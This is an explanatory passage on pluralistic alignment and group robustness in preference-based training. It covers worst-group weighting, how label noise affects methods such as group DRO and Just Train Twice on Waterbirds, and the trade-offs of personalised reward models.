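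Suppose the score gives 20% weight to the lowest group's value and 80% to the average. With a 70/30 split, C scores 0.66 and A 0.56, so the 30% minority is protected. With a 99/1 split, C scores 0.68 and A 0.79, so one person in a hundred doesn't decide for everyone. These results depend on the 20% weight, which somebody has to choose.

Small groups also supply little data, and Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that group DRO can overfit to them. In one Waterbirds model that Sagawa's team trained, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on training photographs. For the largest group, it was 1.0 point lower. Similarly, a model trained on human preferences may learn the choices a few people made without learning what others like them would want.

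Many preference datasets have no group labels, and existing labels may be wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that when only 5% of group labels were wrong, methods that rely on them did worse than one that uses none. Developers can infer the groups instead, but *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that the guesses may be inaccurate and open to misuse. MaxMin-RLHF groups people only by their choices, so it doesn't have to guess anyone's religion or race.

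People within a labelled group also disagree. In the five-country experiment, the training data recorded each country's most popular survey option as its preference. If 55% of Nigerians chose one option, the views of the other 45% were excluded before the robust training began. Smaller groups would capture more of this variation, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that each group would then have fewer respondents.

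Disagreement within a group can also mislead the training. Suppose one group splits 90/10 on a question and another splits 50/50. Even a model that predicts both splits exactly has an average loss of 0.325 on the first group and 0.693 on the second. A method that sets weights only by which group has the largest loss will keep adding weight to the second group, although further training can't reduce that group's loss. It would do the same for a group of careless annotators who click at random.

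One response is to measure each group's loss relative to the lowest loss it could have. Neither the divided group nor the random clickers would then look neglected. Estimating that minimum requires several people's answers to the same question, which most preference datasets lack. Repeating questions could also distinguish careless annotators from people who sincerely disagree with their own group.

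### When mistakes crowd out the minority

Label noise especially harms methods that give more weight to misclassified examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, including a minority of about 240 (5%) in which the background doesn't match the bird. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, and the first model misclassifies every mislabelled photograph and every minority one. The misclassified photographs would then include about 456 mislabelled majority photographs and 216 correctly labelled minority ones. With 30% of labels wrong, the numbers would be about 1,367 and 168.

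*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage by flipping labels at random. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did the same with group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent. The first three rows come from the 2022 paper and the others from the 2026 paper.

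| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Weight on uncertain examples | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Neighbours' vote on labels | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Similarity to a reference set | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

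At 30% noise, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 10.7%, far below chance, so the model had mostly learned the reversed labels. This can happen whenever the extra weight is large. If all the mislabelled examples are in the error set, they outweigh the correctly labelled ones outside it once each counts more than 2.3 times as much (0.7/0.3). Group DRO was less affected but still lost its advantage over ordinary training, even though it had correct group labels.

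The remedies differ in which examples they give extra weight. Oh and colleagues upweight examples where the model is uncertain, whether or not its prediction matches the label. On the lending question, the model is equally uncertain about choices of A and choices of B, so both would gain the same weight and the split would stay at 70/30. Just Train Twice would upweight only the choices of B. If it counted each of them three times, the prediction for A would fall to 44%, whether the 30 people meant their choices or misclicked.

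*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) cleans the labels first, giving each example the most common label among similar examples. This works when the mistakes are scattered. When Jo and colleagues put the mistakes only in the minority groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% with 10% of those groups' labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. This method would also relabel all 30 choices of B as A.

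Their own method starts from a small reference set of correctly labelled examples from minority groups. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble reference examples with the same label, and it still reached 78.3% with 60% of the minority's labels flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a trusted set with group labels. Its method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero.

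Anyone who knows birds can check a reference set of bird photographs. The equivalent for preferences would be a set of choices that people from the minority had confirmed, for instance by making the same choices again later. A method could use this set to learn which choices of B resemble considered advice and which look like slips.

### Giving different users different answers

A developer can also use a personalised reward model, which scores answers for a particular user based on that person's profile or earlier choices, instead of looking for one answer that suits everyone. If the model predicted each person's preference correctly, the developer could use it to give A to the 70 and B to the 30. Everyone would then get an answer worth 1, compared with an average of 0.67 for C.

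New users have no history, but a few choices can indicate which group they probably belong to. Suppose people in each group make their own group's typical choice 80% of the time and the other group's 20% of the time, and a new user has a 30% chance of belonging to the minority. After one choice typical of the minority, that chance rises to 63%, and after three it is 96%. If the groups differed less, it would take many more choices to tell them apart.

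Guessing people's preferences from their demographic group works less well. In the earlier example with 800 people in group X and 200 in group Y, 80% of X and 30% of Y preferred A. Giving A to everyone suits 70% of people. Giving A to X and B to Y suits 78%, but the other 220 people get the wrong answer because of their group. Wu and Bodhwani think it is more defensible to use demographic labels to check how a model treats a population than to assume what any member of it believes.

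Personalisation also has drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. The developer has to collect and store what people reveal about their families, beliefs or health. People with unusual opinions may benefit least, since models of individual annotators already predict them less accurately than other people. A user who always gets the advice they were inclined to follow may never learn that most people would refuse the loan. And some answers, such as a summary for a whole committee, have to serve several people at once.

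A model could instead explain the case for both A and B in the same reply and leave the choice to the user. Wu and Bodhwani call this aim Overton pluralism, and it accounts for only 4 of the 38 entries in their classification of recent work. The model needs no information about the user to do this, but its answers are longer, which some people dislike.
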